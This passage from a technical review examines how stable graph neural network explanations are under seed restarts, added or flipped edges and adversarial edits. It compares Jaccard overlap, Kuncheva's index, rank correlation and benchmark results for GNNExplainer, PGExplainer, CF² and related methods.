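| BA-4Motifs | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| BBBP | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Twitter | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Graph-SST5 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

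DR-CFGNN is the team's own method. It deletes edges from a factual explanation and adds edges that a link-prediction model proposes.

The choice of measure matters a lot for CF². On BBBP, it removes about two edges from molecules that average 25. Even if two pairs of deletions had no edge in common, the edited graphs would still have an overlap of about 0.84, so comparing whole graphs would have made CF² look stable regardless of which edges it deleted. ECaN gives an overlap of 0.34 for CF².

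RSGG-CE scores 0.07 or less everywhere, so it hardly ever repeats an edit. It samples edges from a learned probability distribution, so it might return different edits even for an unchanged graph. ECaN alone doesn't distinguish this randomness from the effect of the noise. Running the explainer twice on the original graph would provide a baseline by showing how much the edits vary without noise.

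Taking the best pair also favours methods that produce many counterfactuals. CF², RSGG-CE and GIST return one per graph, while GCFExplainer and DR-CFGNN can return several. An explainer might propose ten different single-edge deletions, drawn at random from 25 that would each flip the prediction, and draw ten again after the noise. The probability that at least one deletion appears both times is 99.9%, so ECaN would be almost exactly 1 even though the explainer chooses at random. DR-CFGNN probably benefits less from chance than this, since its candidates come from a trained model, but its lead over CF² does not reflect stability alone.

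The average covers only $x$ graphs, so an explainer could fail on most noisy graphs and still score 1 on the rest. On Twitter, CF² found a counterfactual for only 1% of the graphs, so its 0.33 is based on very few sentences. Villia and colleagues therefore report separately how often a counterfactual survives the noise. They found that only GCFExplainer did acceptably across all datasets.

GCFExplainer is a special case because it looks for counterfactuals that apply to large parts of a dataset. If it assigns the same target graph to a molecule before and after one bond changes, the two edit sets differ only by that bond. With 17 edits, about its average on BBBP, the overlap would be around 0.94, close to the reported 0.90. Such a score may mean that the method is robust, or only that its explanations depend little on the individual graph.

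### Where the cut falls

The overlap for factual explanations depends on $k$, the number of top-ranked edges kept. Suppose an explainer always ranks the three bonds of a nitro group first and orders the other 28 bonds of the molecule at random. With $k = 3$, the overlap between two runs is 1. With $k = 10$, the runs share the three nitro bonds plus, on average, $7^2/28 = 1.75$ of the others, and the overlap drops to about 0.31. A reader who sees only the 0.31 would call the explainer unreliable, even though it ranks the three bonds that matter first in every run.

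A larger $k$ may not lower the score further, because the chance level also rises. For a graph of 31 edges, the chance level is 0.09 at $k = 5$, 0.19 at $k = 10$ and 0.48 at $k = 20$. At $k = 31$, the overlap is 1 for any explainer. Plotting the overlap and the chance level against $k$ would show where agreement ends. GNNX-Bench plots sufficiency against $k$ but reports the overlap across seeds and architectures only at $k = 10$.

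A cut is most arbitrary when it falls among edges with nearly equal scores. Edges that are interchangeable because of a symmetry in the molecule have exactly equal scores, and how the software breaks these ties can change the overlap, as Xu's experiment with storage order showed. Near-ties may be much more common. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, a simple rule based on the sign of the edge gradients approximates GNNExplainer. An edge's gradient measures how the GNN's output responds to a small change in that edge's weight, and its sign indicates only whether the output rises or falls.

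If GNNExplainer behaves like this rule, its mask separates helpful edges from unhelpful ones but may rank the helpful ones weakly. The weak ranking is an inference from the approximation, not a result of the paper. Suppose a molecule has 18 edges with the favourable sign, and two runs agree on all of them. If each run selects ten of the 18 more or less at random, the expected overlap is only about 0.38, whereas comparing the full sets of favourable edges would give 1.

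Dropping edges below a threshold avoids splitting such a group, as long as the threshold falls in a gap between scores, but it brings back the problem of unequal sizes. If one run returns six edges and another returns twelve, the overlap can't exceed 0.5, even when the larger set contains the smaller.

### Other measures

The simplest alternative is the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges that belong to exactly one of the two sets. For two sets of size $k$ it equals $2(k-s)$, so it carries the same information as the Jaccard overlap and has the same problem with chance. It is more useful for counterfactuals because it is the same whether one compares the edited graphs or the edits themselves. Edges that both runs left unchanged cancel out, so the graphs differ only on the edges where the edits differ. For example, two different single deletions are at a distance of 2 in a graph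 of any size, the maximum for two one-edge explanations.

Rank correlation compares the whole ordering of the edges and needs no $k$. It is 1 for identical orderings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, so it needs no correction for chance. But it gives the bottom of the ranking the same weight as the top. For the explainer that always ranks the nitro group first and the other 28 bonds at random, the expected Spearman correlation is about 0.26. This understates the explainer's stability on the nitro group at least as much as the overlap of 0.31 at ten edges does. A version that gives the top ranks more weight would better measure what a chemist cares about.

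Kuncheva's index, from work on feature selection, keeps the sets and subtracts what chance would give:

$$I = \frac{s - k^2/m}{k - k^2/m}$$

The chance-corrected index is 0 when two sets share as many edges as random ones would on average, and 1 when they are identical. For two ten-edge sets with a Jaccard overlap of 0.5, the index is 0.13 on AIDS, 0.51 on Mutagenicity and 0.63 on IMDB-B. The correction changes GNNExplainer's seed scores from 0.80 to about 0.71 on AIDS and from 0.18 to about 0.22 on IMDB-B. This narrows the gap between the two datasets but leaves most of it, so chance doesn't explain why restarts agree so much less on IMDB-B. For a graph with exactly ten edges, the index is undefined (zero divided by zero), while the Jaccard overlap is automatically 1. Undefined is the better result, because such a graph carries no information about stability.

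Kuncheva's formula requires sets of equal size. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, remove this restriction and treat any number of runs at once. In terms of edges, their measure is

$$1 - \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e} v_e}{\frac{\bar{k}}{m}\left(1-\frac{\bar{k}}{m}\right)}$$

where $v_e$ is the variance, across runs, of whether edge $e$ is in the explanation, and $\bar{k}$ is the mean size of the explanations. The denominator is the variance one would expect if the explainer picked its edges at random. When all sets have the same size, the result agrees with Kuncheva's index. The measure would suit explainers that threshold their masks, and it would replace three pairwise seed scores with a single number. Both indices assume a fixed list of candidate edges, so after an edit to the graph one would have to restrict them to the edges that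 both versions contain.

None of these measures gives credit for returning an equivalent edge. The fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which Hajiramezanali and co-authors use as the basis of their consistency metric, can do so. It matches the nodes of one explanation to those of the other and looks for the cheapest matching. In a simple form it is

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,i',j,j'} \left[(1-\alpha)\, d(x_i, y_j) + \alpha\, |C_{ii'} - D_{jj'}|\right] \pi_{ij}\,\pi_{i'j'}$$

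Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the weight matching node $i$ of the first explanation to node $j$ of the second, and $d(x_i, y_j)$ is the difference between their features. $C$ and $D$ describe how the nodes of each explanation are connected, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between features and structure. If one explanation of dinitrobenzene selects the left nitro group and the other selects the right, the two groups match exactly and the distance is 0. The Jaccard overlap is also 0, but on that measure 0 means complete disagreement.

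This tolerance suits a chemist who wants to know what kind of group matters, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know which of two similar groups the GNN used, for instance if the network responds only to the one next to a ring. The distance is also harder to interpret than a count of shared edges. Hajiramezanali's group found that current explainers did not perform well even by this looser standard.

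### Explainers that ignore the model

Measures that only compare explanations with each other, such as Jaccard overlap, cannot detect that the explanations have nothing to do with the model. For example, an explainer that returns the first ten edges of every graph in storage order, without using the GNN, scores 1 across seeds and architectures. It also scores 1 after an edge is added, provided the new edge goes to the end of the list. Correcting for chance doesn't reveal the problem, because the edge sets are identical.

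The problem seems to occur outside contrived cases too. *Measuring What Matters*, a framework published by Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues in July 2026, tested eight explainers on ten tasks and generated about two million explanations. It reports generally high stability but "severely lacking pertinence" in several widely used methods. Pertinence here means how much better an explanation's ranking of edges is than a random one.

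To compute it, they delete edges in the order of the explanation until the prediction changes, up to a limit of 100, and record the model's output after each deletion. They do the same with random orders. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the explanation's order lowers the output strictly more than a random order does:

$$\text{Pertinence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[C_{\text{del}}(r) < C^{(j)}_{\text{rand}}(r)\right]$$

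where $K$ is the number of deletions, $N$ is the number of random orders, and $C(r)$ is the output after $r$ deletions. Storage order would win about half of the comparisons at best, unless the order happened to reflect what the GNN uses.

Their stability score covers restarts only and doesn't use the Jaccard overlap. They scale each vector of edge scores $s_1$, $s_2$ to length 1 and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2 \rVert_2}{2}$$

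The measure $\rho$ avoids the choice of $k$ and is insensitive to near-ties, since a tiny change in a score changes $\rho$ only slightly. But it has a high chance level. If no score is negative, as in an ordinary edge mask, two scaled vectors are at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart, and $\rho$ can't fall below 0.29. Two masks filled with independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.65 on a large graph. Two sets of ten edges that share five would score 0.5, while their Jaccard overlap would be 0.33. A high $\rho$ is therefore weaker evidence of stability than an equally high Jaccard overlap, at least for explainers whose scores are never negative.

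Of the two 2026 frameworks, the one by Nerini and colleagues compares continuous scores between restarts, while the one by Villia and colleagues compares sets of edits before and after noise. Neither corrects its stability score for chance, although pertinence supplies a random baseline for explanation quality. Their figures can't be compared directly with each other or with those of GNNX-Bench. Converting them requires the edge scores or edge sets of individual graphs.

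## Adding and removing edges

If adding or removing edges changes an explanation, that counts against the explainer only if the explanation changes more than the model's behavior does. Checking this requires measuring both changes, and published tests differ in how much they record about the model.

### Bounds on how far an explanation can move

Agarwal and colleagues derived upper bounds on instability for three explainers: VanillaGrad, GraphMASK and GraphLIME. Each bound limits the distance between the explanation of a node $u$ and that of a slightly altered copy $u'$ for which the GNN makes the same prediction. For VanillaGrad and GraphMASK, the proofs rest on Lipschitz continuity. A function $g$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant $C$ such that, for all inputs $a$ and $b$,

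$$\lVert g(a) - g(b) \rVert \le C\, \lVert a - b \rVert$$

In words, a difference between two inputs can grow by at most a factor of $C$ on its way to the output.

VanillaGrad explains a prediction by the gradient of the GNN's loss with respect to the node's features. A feature gets a high score if a small change in it would change the loss a lot. The proof uses a GNN with one message-passing layer and a classifier:

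$$h_u = \text{softplus}\Big(W_a x_u + W_n \sum_{v \in N(u)} x_v\Big), \qquad \hat{y}_u = \text{softmax}(W_{fc} h_u + b)$$

The matrix $W_a$ acts on the node's own features $x_u$, $W_n$ acts on those of its neighbours, and $W_{fc}$ belongs to the classifier. With $y_u$ for the true label and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, which is the derivative of softplus, the chain rule gives the gradient

$$\nabla_{x_u} f = (y_u - \hat{y}_u)\, W_{fc}^T\, \sigma\Big(W_a x_u + W_n \sum_{v \in N(u)} x_v\Big)\, W_a^T$$

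Now subtract this from the gradient for $u'$. The label, the prediction and the weights are the same for both, so only the sigmoid term differs. The sigmoid can't enlarge a difference, and a matrix can enlarge one by at most its norm. Multiplying these factors gives

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_{u'}} f - \nabla_{x_u} f \rVert \le \gamma_3 \lVert x_{u'} - x_u \rVert, \qquad \gamma_3 = \lVert y_u - \hat{y}_u \rVert\, \lVert W_{fc}^T \rVert\, \lVert W_a \rVert\, \lVert W_a^T \rVert$$

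The model's weights appear in the bound because the gradient passes back through the same matrices that produced the prediction. The version for deeper networks includes a norm for every message-passing layer. With three layers, the bound contains five norms, so doubling all of them multiplies the bound by 32. Large weights also let the GNN's own output change more, so the bound allows the largest changes in the explanation where the model itself may be unstable.

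For edited edges, however, the proof has a gap. An edit to the edges of $u$ changes only the sum over its neighbours, and the proof drops that sum because rewiring is unlikely. If nothing but an edge changes, then $x_{u'} = x_u$ and the right-hand side is zero. The bound would then imply that the gradient can't change at all, which is false in general. The same steps with the sum left in give

$$\lVert y_u - \hat{y}_u \rVert\, \lVert W_{fc}^T \rVert\, \lVert W_a^T \rVert \Big( \lVert W_a \rVert\, \lVert x_{u'} - x_u \rVert + \lVert W_n \rVert\, \Big\lVert \sum_{v \in N(u')} x_v - \sum_{v \in N(u)} x_v \Big\rVert \Big)$$

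So a bound also exists for edge edits, but it isn't necessarily small. Noise added to a feature can be tiny, whereas a new neighbour adds its entire feature vector to the sum.

The GraphMASK bound is more useful here. GraphMASK learns, for each layer of the GNN, which edges one can drop and replace with a learned baseline. A small network computes a score $z$ for an edge from $q$, the joined vectors of the two nodes at its ends. This network trains on many examples, after which its weights stay fixed. For an edge that exists both before and after the alteration,

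$$\lVert z' - z \rVert \le \gamma_4\, \lVert q' - q \rVert$$

where $\gamma_4$ is the product of the norms of the scoring network's two weight matrices and the constants of its activation and normalisation. These weights are the explainer's own. The GNN enters through $q$, so the bound directly compares the change in the explanation with the change in the GNN's vectors. In the first layer, $q$ contains only node features, and an edge edit can't affect the scores of the surviving edges at all. For a newly added edge there is no earlier score to compare with, so the bound doesn't apply.

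GraphLIME fits a simpler model to the GNN's predictions around a node and returns weights for the node's features. Its bound depends on the noise in those features and on how similar the nodes' features and predictions are. The bound does not include edges or the GNN's weight matrices. GraphLIME is still interesting because, like GNNExplainer, it solves a new optimisation problem for each prediction. Agarwal's group could bound its answer because that problem is convex and they could write its solution as a formula after setting aside the penalty that limits the number of features.

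GNNExplainer and CF² have no such formula. Suppose GNNExplainer's loss has two low points for a molecule with two nitro groups, 0.30 at the left group and 0.31 at the right. An edit that raises only the first value by 0.02 gives the right group the lower loss. The loss has hardly changed, but if the explainer finds the lowest point both times, the two explanations have no edge in common. A Lipschitz constant for the GNN does not rule out such a jump. Near-ties at the top-$k$ cut can cause a similar jump in any explainer, including GraphMASK.

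On a graph of 1,000 customers of a German bank, the measured changes for the three explainers never exceeded their bounds. This result is compatible with the theory but provides little evidence about edge changes alone, because the test altered features and edges together.

### Instability scores and random baselines

The same paper reports experiments with seven explainers and two random baselines. For each test node, Agarwal and colleagues made an altered copy by adding noise to about a tenth of the feature values and rewiring edges with a small probability. They explained both versions, kept the top 25% of edges or features, and calculated a normalised distance between the two masks. Lower values are better. The results for the edge baseline and three explainers on six of the datasets are:

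| Dataset | Random edges | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GraphMASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.367 | 0.270 |
| Recidivism | 0.376 | 0.374 | 0.371 | 0.251 |
| Credit defaulter | 0.376 | 0.375 | 0.364 | 0.036 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 0.378 | 0.376 | 0.381 | 0.125 |
| Cora | 0.196 | 0.377 | 0.372 | 0.600 |
| PubMed | 0.195 | 0.192 | 0.367 | 0.742 |

Two masks that each select a quarter of the edges at random differ on $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$ of the edges, which corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of about 0.14. On the first four datasets, the values for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are within 0.012 of 0.375. After a small change to the graph, their new explanations therefore overlap with the old ones about as much as two random selections would.

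The last two rows are harder to interpret. Two sets that each contain a quarter of the edges can differ on at most half of all edges, yet GraphMASK scored 0.742 on PubMed, so either the masks were a different size there or the distance was scaled differently. GNNExplainer can score features as well as edges, and one of the paper's charts groups it with the explainers of node features, so its results may describe feature masks. On MUTAG, the only graph-classification dataset, it scored 0.490, which makes it less stable than random edges (0.366) and about as stable as random node features (0.492).

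These scores don't show that the alteration caused the instability. An explainer that gives a different answer on every run would score 0.375 even if the graph stayed the same. To separate the effect of the alteration from variation between runs, one would have to explain the node twice on the unaltered graph and use the distance between those two explanations as a baseline.

GraphXAI, a library for testing GNN explainers, adds a check on the model. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, count an altered graph only if the GNN gives it the same label and its output or internal vectors have moved by no more than a tiny amount $\delta$. Among the altered versions $S'$ of a graph $S$ that pass, they look for the one with the most different explanation:

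$$\text{GES}(S) = \max_{S' \in \mathcal{B}(S)} D(M_S, M_{S'})$$

GES stands for graph explanation stability, although higher values mean less stability. $M_S$ is the explanation mask, $\mathcal{B}(S)$ contains the altered versions that pass the filter, and $D$ is the cosine distance. For two sets of ten edges that share five, $D$ is 0.5. A high score means that the explanations changed more than the model's output, because the filter removes the cases in which the output changed.

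Taking the maximum makes the metric strict. If an explainer returns the same edges for nine altered graphs and entirely different ones for the tenth, it scores 1, the same as an explainer that changes everything each time. Trying more alterations can also raise the score but never lower it, so two studies have to use the same number of alterations for a fair comparison.

GraphXAI's tests covered eight explainers, on molecules and on synthetic graphs with planted patterns, such as a five-node "house". PGExplainer was the most stable, with an average instability about 35% below that of the others. That seems to contradict its near-random scores on the credit graphs. The two studies used different graphs and distance measures, and GraphXAI excludes alterations that affect the model, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the discrepancy. SubgraphX, which uses tree search to find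 explanatory subgraphs, was the most accurate, coming closest to the planted patterns.

### Added edges in GNNX-Bench

Kosan and colleagues tested factual explainers on real-world graphs by adding edges only:

1. They explained the original graph and kept the edges with the highest scores.
2. They picked $x$ pairs of unconnected nodes at random and joined each pair with a new edge.
3. They explained the enlarged graph with the same trained GNN. GNNExplainer and CF² ran a new optimisation, while the inductive explainers applied the scoring networks they had already learned.
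4. They computed the Jaccard overlap between the two edge sets and plotted it against $x$.

The inductive explainers had higher overlaps than the transductive ones throughout. RCExplainer and PGExplainer had the highest, followed by TAGExplainer, with CF² and GNNExplainer below them. Overlaps were lower on IMDB-B, whose networks of actors are dense, than on the sparser datasets. These results appear as curves without a table, so they are better evidence for the ranking than for the size of the gaps.

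The team attributes the low overlaps on IMDB-B to its larger number of edges, which gives the explainer more to choose from. This fits the overlap expected by chance, which for ten-edge explanations is only 0.05 on IMDB-B, against 0.45 on AIDS. Chance also contributes to the slope of the curves, because every added edge is a new candidate. After five additions, the chance overlap falls from 0.45 to about 0.31 in an average AIDS molecule but hardly falls in an average IMDB-B network.

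But the same $x$ is a much smaller change on IMDB-B. Five extra edges are a 31% increase for an average AIDS molecule and a 5% increase for an average IMDB-B network. The additions are also more plausible on IMDB-B, where a new edge means that another pair of actors appeared in a film together. A random new bond often creates a molecule that can't exist, and the GNN wasn't trained on such graphs. If explanations are still the least stable on IMDB-B, the size of the edit can't be the reason.

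A more likely reason, which the benchmark doesn't test, is that many edges in these networks are interchangeable. Actors in the same film are all connected to each other, so six actors known only from that film are joined by 15 edges that the GNN can't distinguish. When an explainer has to select ten edges from several such groups, its selection is almost arbitrary, and one added edge may be enough to change it.

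The overlap curves don't show how much the GNN's predictions changed, because they average over all graphs, including any whose label the new edges changed. The benchmark's counterfactual results give some idea of how easily labels change. In the test graphs, RCExplainer found a single edge deletion that changed the GCN's label for about 60% of the Mutagenicity molecules, 28% of the IMDB-B networks, 9% of the AIDS molecules and 4% of the proteins. These deletions were chosen for their effect, so random additions should change fewer labels. Still, when an explanation changes on Mutagenicity, the reason may be that the model's prediction changed too, which is much less likely on Proteins.

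Kosan's team also measured sufficiency under the same noise, using explanations of ten edges. On Mutagenicity and AIDS, sufficiency mostly fell as they added more edges. On Proteins and IMDB-B, it fell for some explainers and held steady for others. The team concludes that the GNN may still predict the same class even though the explanation has changed.

The cases where sufficiency held steady are the benchmark's best evidence that explanations can change more than the model does. On IMDB-B, some explainers returned clearly different edges that preserved the label about as often as before. This evidence is limited because sufficiency only measures whether the label is preserved. The GNN's confidence may have dropped from 0.95 to 0.55 without affecting the score, and the edges it relies on may also have changed. GraphXAI's filter on the output or internal vectors would detect a drop of that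 size. Adding such a filter to GNNX-Bench would not require rerunning the explainers, because it needs only the GNN's output on the original and noisy graphs.

### Why inductive explainers score higher

GNNExplainer, a transductive method, runs a new optimisation on each graph, including the noisy one, so it never has to generalise to unseen data. The inductive explainers do have to generalise, but not very far, since most of the noisy graphs are near-copies of their training graphs. This doesn't fit the explanation by Kosan and colleagues, who say the result is to be expected because transductive methods can't generalise to unseen data.

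A simpler explanation is that an inductive explainer's weights are fixed. As long as PGExplainer's weights stay the same, similar vectors at the ends of an edge lead to similar scores. The bound for GraphMASK rests on the same reasoning. In a GCN with three layers, an added edge can only affect the vectors of nodes within three steps of it, so edges between nodes farther away keep exactly the same scores. GNNExplainer adjusts all the scores together to preserve one prediction for the whole graph, so a local edit can change scores anywhere.

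Fixed weights also remove the effect of the explainer seed. With no edges added, a trained scoring network that assigns scores deterministically returns the same explanation twice, so the overlap is 1. GNNExplainer starts from a random mask, and restarting it on unchanged Mutagenicity molecules gave an overlap of about 0.47. If it also drew a new seed for each noisy graph, its curve would start near 0.47 even with no edges added. The inductive explainers would then appear more robust to noise for a reason unrelated to noise.

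The results for CF² show that the seed is not the only source of instability. On Mutagenicity, CF² restarts agree at 0.77, while three PGExplainers trained from different seeds agree at 0.62 to 0.75. Where CF² scores lower than PGExplainer under noise, its new optimisation is probably responding to the added edges. Whether CF² responds too strongly or PGExplainer too weakly depends on how much the GNN has changed.

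The team's more specific explanations don't settle this either. They credit RCExplainer's stability to its search for edges that resist noise, and PGExplainer's to its assumption that edges enter the explanation independently. They suspect that TAGExplainer overfits because it relies only on gradients. These explanations are plausible, but all three explainers reuse fixed weights, and the benchmark has no comparison that isolates a single design choice.

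A simple control would be to run the same noise test on PGExplainer with an untrained scoring network whose weights are random. If its overlap is nearly as high as the trained version's, the stability comes from reusing weights and not from anything the explainer has learned about the GNN. Wang and colleagues found that PGExplainer seemed to locate relevant edges even in a degenerate model, which is another reason to run this control.

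Fixed weights can be useful, for example to a chemist who wants one consistent rule for scoring bonds across thousands of similar molecules. But they are also part of the reason for PGExplainer's high overlap under noise, so the overlap doesn't show that its edges are closer to what the GNN uses than GNNExplainer's are.

### Flipped edges and altered features

The benchmark's factual tests include deletions only in a second experiment, where Kosan's team flipped edges by either removing an existing edge or connecting two unconnected nodes. They ran four factual explainers on four datasets and found that overlap dropped more than when they added edges. GNNExplainer again had the largest drop.

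The team calls this an adversarial attack in the text but a "random edge flip" in the chart's caption. The two descriptions may be compatible, because the team used an existing attack method with a query size of one. If that means the method could query the GNN only once, it had no earlier outputs to guide its flips, which would have been close to random. The experiment would then be a second noise test and show little about how explanations hold up against a determined attacker.

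Deletions limit how much the explanations can overlap, but if the flips were random, this explains only a small part of the extra drop. An average AIDS molecule has about 115 pairs of atoms, so a random flip has a 9% chance of removing one of the ten edges in the explanation. In an average IMDB-B network, the chance is about 5%. The best possible mean overlap therefore falls by less than 0.02 per flip. Only 14% of the pairs of atoms in AIDS share a bond, so most flips there add an edge. If the gap between the two experiments is large on AIDS, something other than the deletions must account for it.

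The benchmark also includes a test that keeps the edges fixed and alters the features of 10% to 50% of the nodes. The explainer has the same edges to choose from, so added or missing edges cannot lower the overlap. GNNExplainer was still the least stable on both datasets tested. Its weakness is therefore not limited to structural changes, which again suggests that much of it comes from running a new optimisation.

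### Counterfactual explainers under noise

Kosan and colleagues trained the counterfactual explainers RCExplainer and CLEAR on clean graphs and applied them to the noisy ones without retraining, but they retrained CF² on the noisy graphs. RCExplainer and CF² had nearly identical overlaps, although RCExplainer needed fewer edits and changed the label more often. CLEAR was very unstable on IMDB-B and ran out of memory on Mutagenicity and Proteins.

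The team says that CF² benefits from its training on noisy graphs. This fits poorly with their account of the factual test, where they treat a new optimisation on the noisy graph as a disadvantage.

The near-tie is probably due more to comparing whole edited graphs. Suppose five edges are added to a Mutagenicity molecule with 31 bonds, and the explainer deletes one bond before the addition and one after. The overlap is 0.86 if it deletes the same bond both times and 0.81 if it deletes a different one. Most of the drop from 1 comes from the five added edges, and the explainer's choice of bond accounts for only 0.05.

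The overlap also covers only graphs for which the explainer finds a counterfactual both times. The Proteins test set has about 111 graphs, and RCExplainer found a counterfactual for about 4% of them even without noise. Its curve on that dataset is therefore based on roughly four proteins. CF² found none at some noise levels, so the chart has no points for it there.

The questions about GNNX-Bench's 2023 curves remain open because neither set of measurements published in 2026 repeats its noise test for factual explainers. Villia and colleagues' ECaN scores cover only counterfactual explainers, and Nerini and colleagues' stability scores cover only restarts.

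### The most damaging edits

Testing random edits shows their average effect on explanations, but changing two particular edges out of hundreds of possible ones may do much more damage. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, searched for such damaging edits and set three conditions to exclude trivial cases. The GNN had to keep predicting the correct label, the altered graph had to remain structurally similar to the original, and every edge of the original explanation had to stay in the graph, so an explainer could always have returned its original explanation.

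Changing two edges could replace 70% of the explanatory edges, which is a Jaccard overlap of 0.18 for two sets of equal size. The edits also transferred to another type of explainer, where changing two edges replaced half of the explanation, an overlap of 0.33. The original edges all remained available, so the limit that applies to deletions does not affect these figures.

Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with a GNN that detects malicious users of a social network. A sensible explanation for flagging a user would point to links with other malicious accounts. After a few links are added, the GNN may still flag the user correctly while the explainer points to links with ordinary users. A moderator who trusts the explanation might then flag those users too. A good average score in a noise test does not rule out such a case, so some later methods aim for certified explanations, whose guarantees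 hold for every edit up to a certain size.

The result is strong evidence that a correct label doesn't guarantee a similar explanation, but weaker evidence that the explanation changed more than the model did, because the condition on the GNN concerns only its label. If the added links contributed to the prediction, a correct explanation would include some of them. GraphXAI's stricter condition on the model's output or internal vectors would make this less likely.

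Part of the change may not come from the edit. When Kosan's team reran GNNExplainer with new seeds on unchanged IMDB-B networks, two of the three overlaps between explanations were 0.18 and the third was 0.19. The datasets and GNNs differ, so the match with the worst-case figure is a coincidence. Still, on some graphs a new seed alone can replace about seven out of ten edges in an explanation.

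## Restarting the explainer from another seed

A restart leaves the graph and the GNN unchanged, so any difference between the explanations comes from the explainer. GNNExplainer is a good case for studying where in the explainer the difference arises, because it is simple and had the lowest agreement between restarts on most datasets in GNNX-Bench.

### From a random mask to ten edges

Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the subgraph with the highest mutual information with the prediction, meaning that knowing the subgraph removes the most uncertainty about what the GNN will predict. There are too many subgraphs to check, so GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. It then proceeds as follows:

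1. It draws a random number $m_e$ close to zero for each edge $e$.
2. It turns the number into a weight with the sigmoid function, $\omega_e = 1/(1+e^{-m_e})$, a step that *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) writes out. Since $m_e = 0$ gives 0.5, every edge starts at about half strength.
3. It runs the GNN on the graph with these edge weights and computes a loss.
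4. It moves each $m_e$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps.
5. The user keeps the $k$ edges with the highest weights.

With $\hat y$ for the label that the GNN $\Phi$ gave the whole graph and $G_\Omega$ for the weighted graph, the loss in common implementations is

$$L(\Omega) = -\log P_\Phi(\hat y \mid G_\Omega) + \alpha \sum_e \omega_e - \frac{\beta}{|E|}\sum_e \big[\omega_e \log \omega_e + (1-\omega_e)\log(1-\omega_e)\big]$$

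The first term is low when the GNN still predicts the original label with confidence. The second, the size penalty, pushes all weights down. The third, the entropy penalty, is highest for a weight of 0.5, so it pushes weights towards 0 or 1.

For a fixed GNN, explanations vary between runs only because of the random numbers in the first step. Li and colleagues note that explainers of this type can also start from a fixed mask. Every run would then give the same explanation, though not necessarily a better one.

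The starting point would matter less if the loss were convex, meaning that the loss halfway between two masks is never higher than the average of their losses. All local minima of a convex loss are equally low, so gradient descent can't get trapped in a worse one. Ying's group assumed convexity to justify replacing an average over many random subgraphs with a single weighted graph, but they acknowledged that the assumption doesn't hold for neural networks in practice.

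### Two edges that can replace each other

Suppose a GNN recognises a toxic structure through either of two edges, and its confidence depends only on the larger of their weights. Something like this can happen in GNNX-Bench, whose GNNs take the maximum over all nodes. Let the loss be

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(6\max(\omega_1,\omega_2) - 3\big) + 0.1\,(\omega_1+\omega_2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. One run starts with weights of 0.52 and 0.48. Raising the first weight improves the prediction, while the second has no effect on it and only adds to the size penalty. The first weight therefore rises towards 1 and the second falls towards 0. Another run starts at 0.48 and 0.52 and ends the other way round. Both runs reach a loss of about 0.15. Halfway between the two results, where both weights are 0.5, the loss is 0.79, so it is not convex. If the user keeps one edge, the overlap is 0.

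The edges don't have to be exactly equivalent. If the second edge worked 2% better than the first, the first run would still settle on the first edge, because that edge has the larger effect at the start.

The entropy penalty can create two low points in the loss even for an edge that has no influence on the prediction. The derivative with respect to $\omega_e$ is $-\beta m_e/|E|$ for the entropy penalty and $\alpha$ for the size penalty. The edge's weight therefore rises if $m_e$ starts above $\alpha|E|/\beta$ and falls if it starts below. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* uses $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\beta = 1$ in one experiment. For a molecule with 31 bonds, these values put the threshold at $m_e = 0.155$, or a weight of 0.54. If the initial values of $m_e$ have a standard deviation of 0.25, about a quarter of the irrelevant bonds start above the threshold. Their weights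 then move towards 1, and they can displace relevant bonds from the top ten.

Stopping early preserves more of the random start. In the same experiment, GNNExplainer ran for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.003. If the optimiser is Adam, a common choice, each step changes $m_e$ by roughly the learning rate, so $m_e$ can move by about 0.3 in 100 steps. That is hardly more than the spread of 0.25 assumed for the starting numbers. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so an edge that helps the prediction strongly rises about as fast as one that helps it weakly, and the one that started ahead may well finish ahead. GNNX-Bench took GNNExplainer from another code base and may have used other settings, so this calculation shows only how large the effect can be.

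### What the sign of a gradient leaves to the seed

The 2025 edge-gradient analysis makes it possible to say more about which edges depend on the seed. It begins with a GNN that has a single linear layer. Each edge then makes a fixed contribution $c_e$ to the output, and the probability of the predicted label is

$$P = \sigma\Big(\sum_e c_e\,\omega_e\Big)$$

Without penalties, the best mask gives a weight of 1 to every edge with a positive contribution and 0 to every edge with a negative one, regardless of the contribution's size.

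The prediction loss in this simple case is convex, so with enough steps every run approaches the same mask. The top ten edges can still vary, because the helpful edges all end up with weights close to 1 and their order depends on the small differences left when the run stops. Kosan and colleagues attribute the variation between seeds to a non-convex loss, but selecting the top $k$ edges can produce variation even when the loss is convex.

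For deeper GNNs, the analysis needs the stronger assumption that the gradient of the output with respect to an edge's weight keeps the same sign at every weight from 0 to 1. GNNExplainer should then raise the weight if the sign is positive and lower it if the sign is negative. The formal setting covers only binary node classification with sum aggregation, and it treats each edge separately, as though the other weights stayed fixed.

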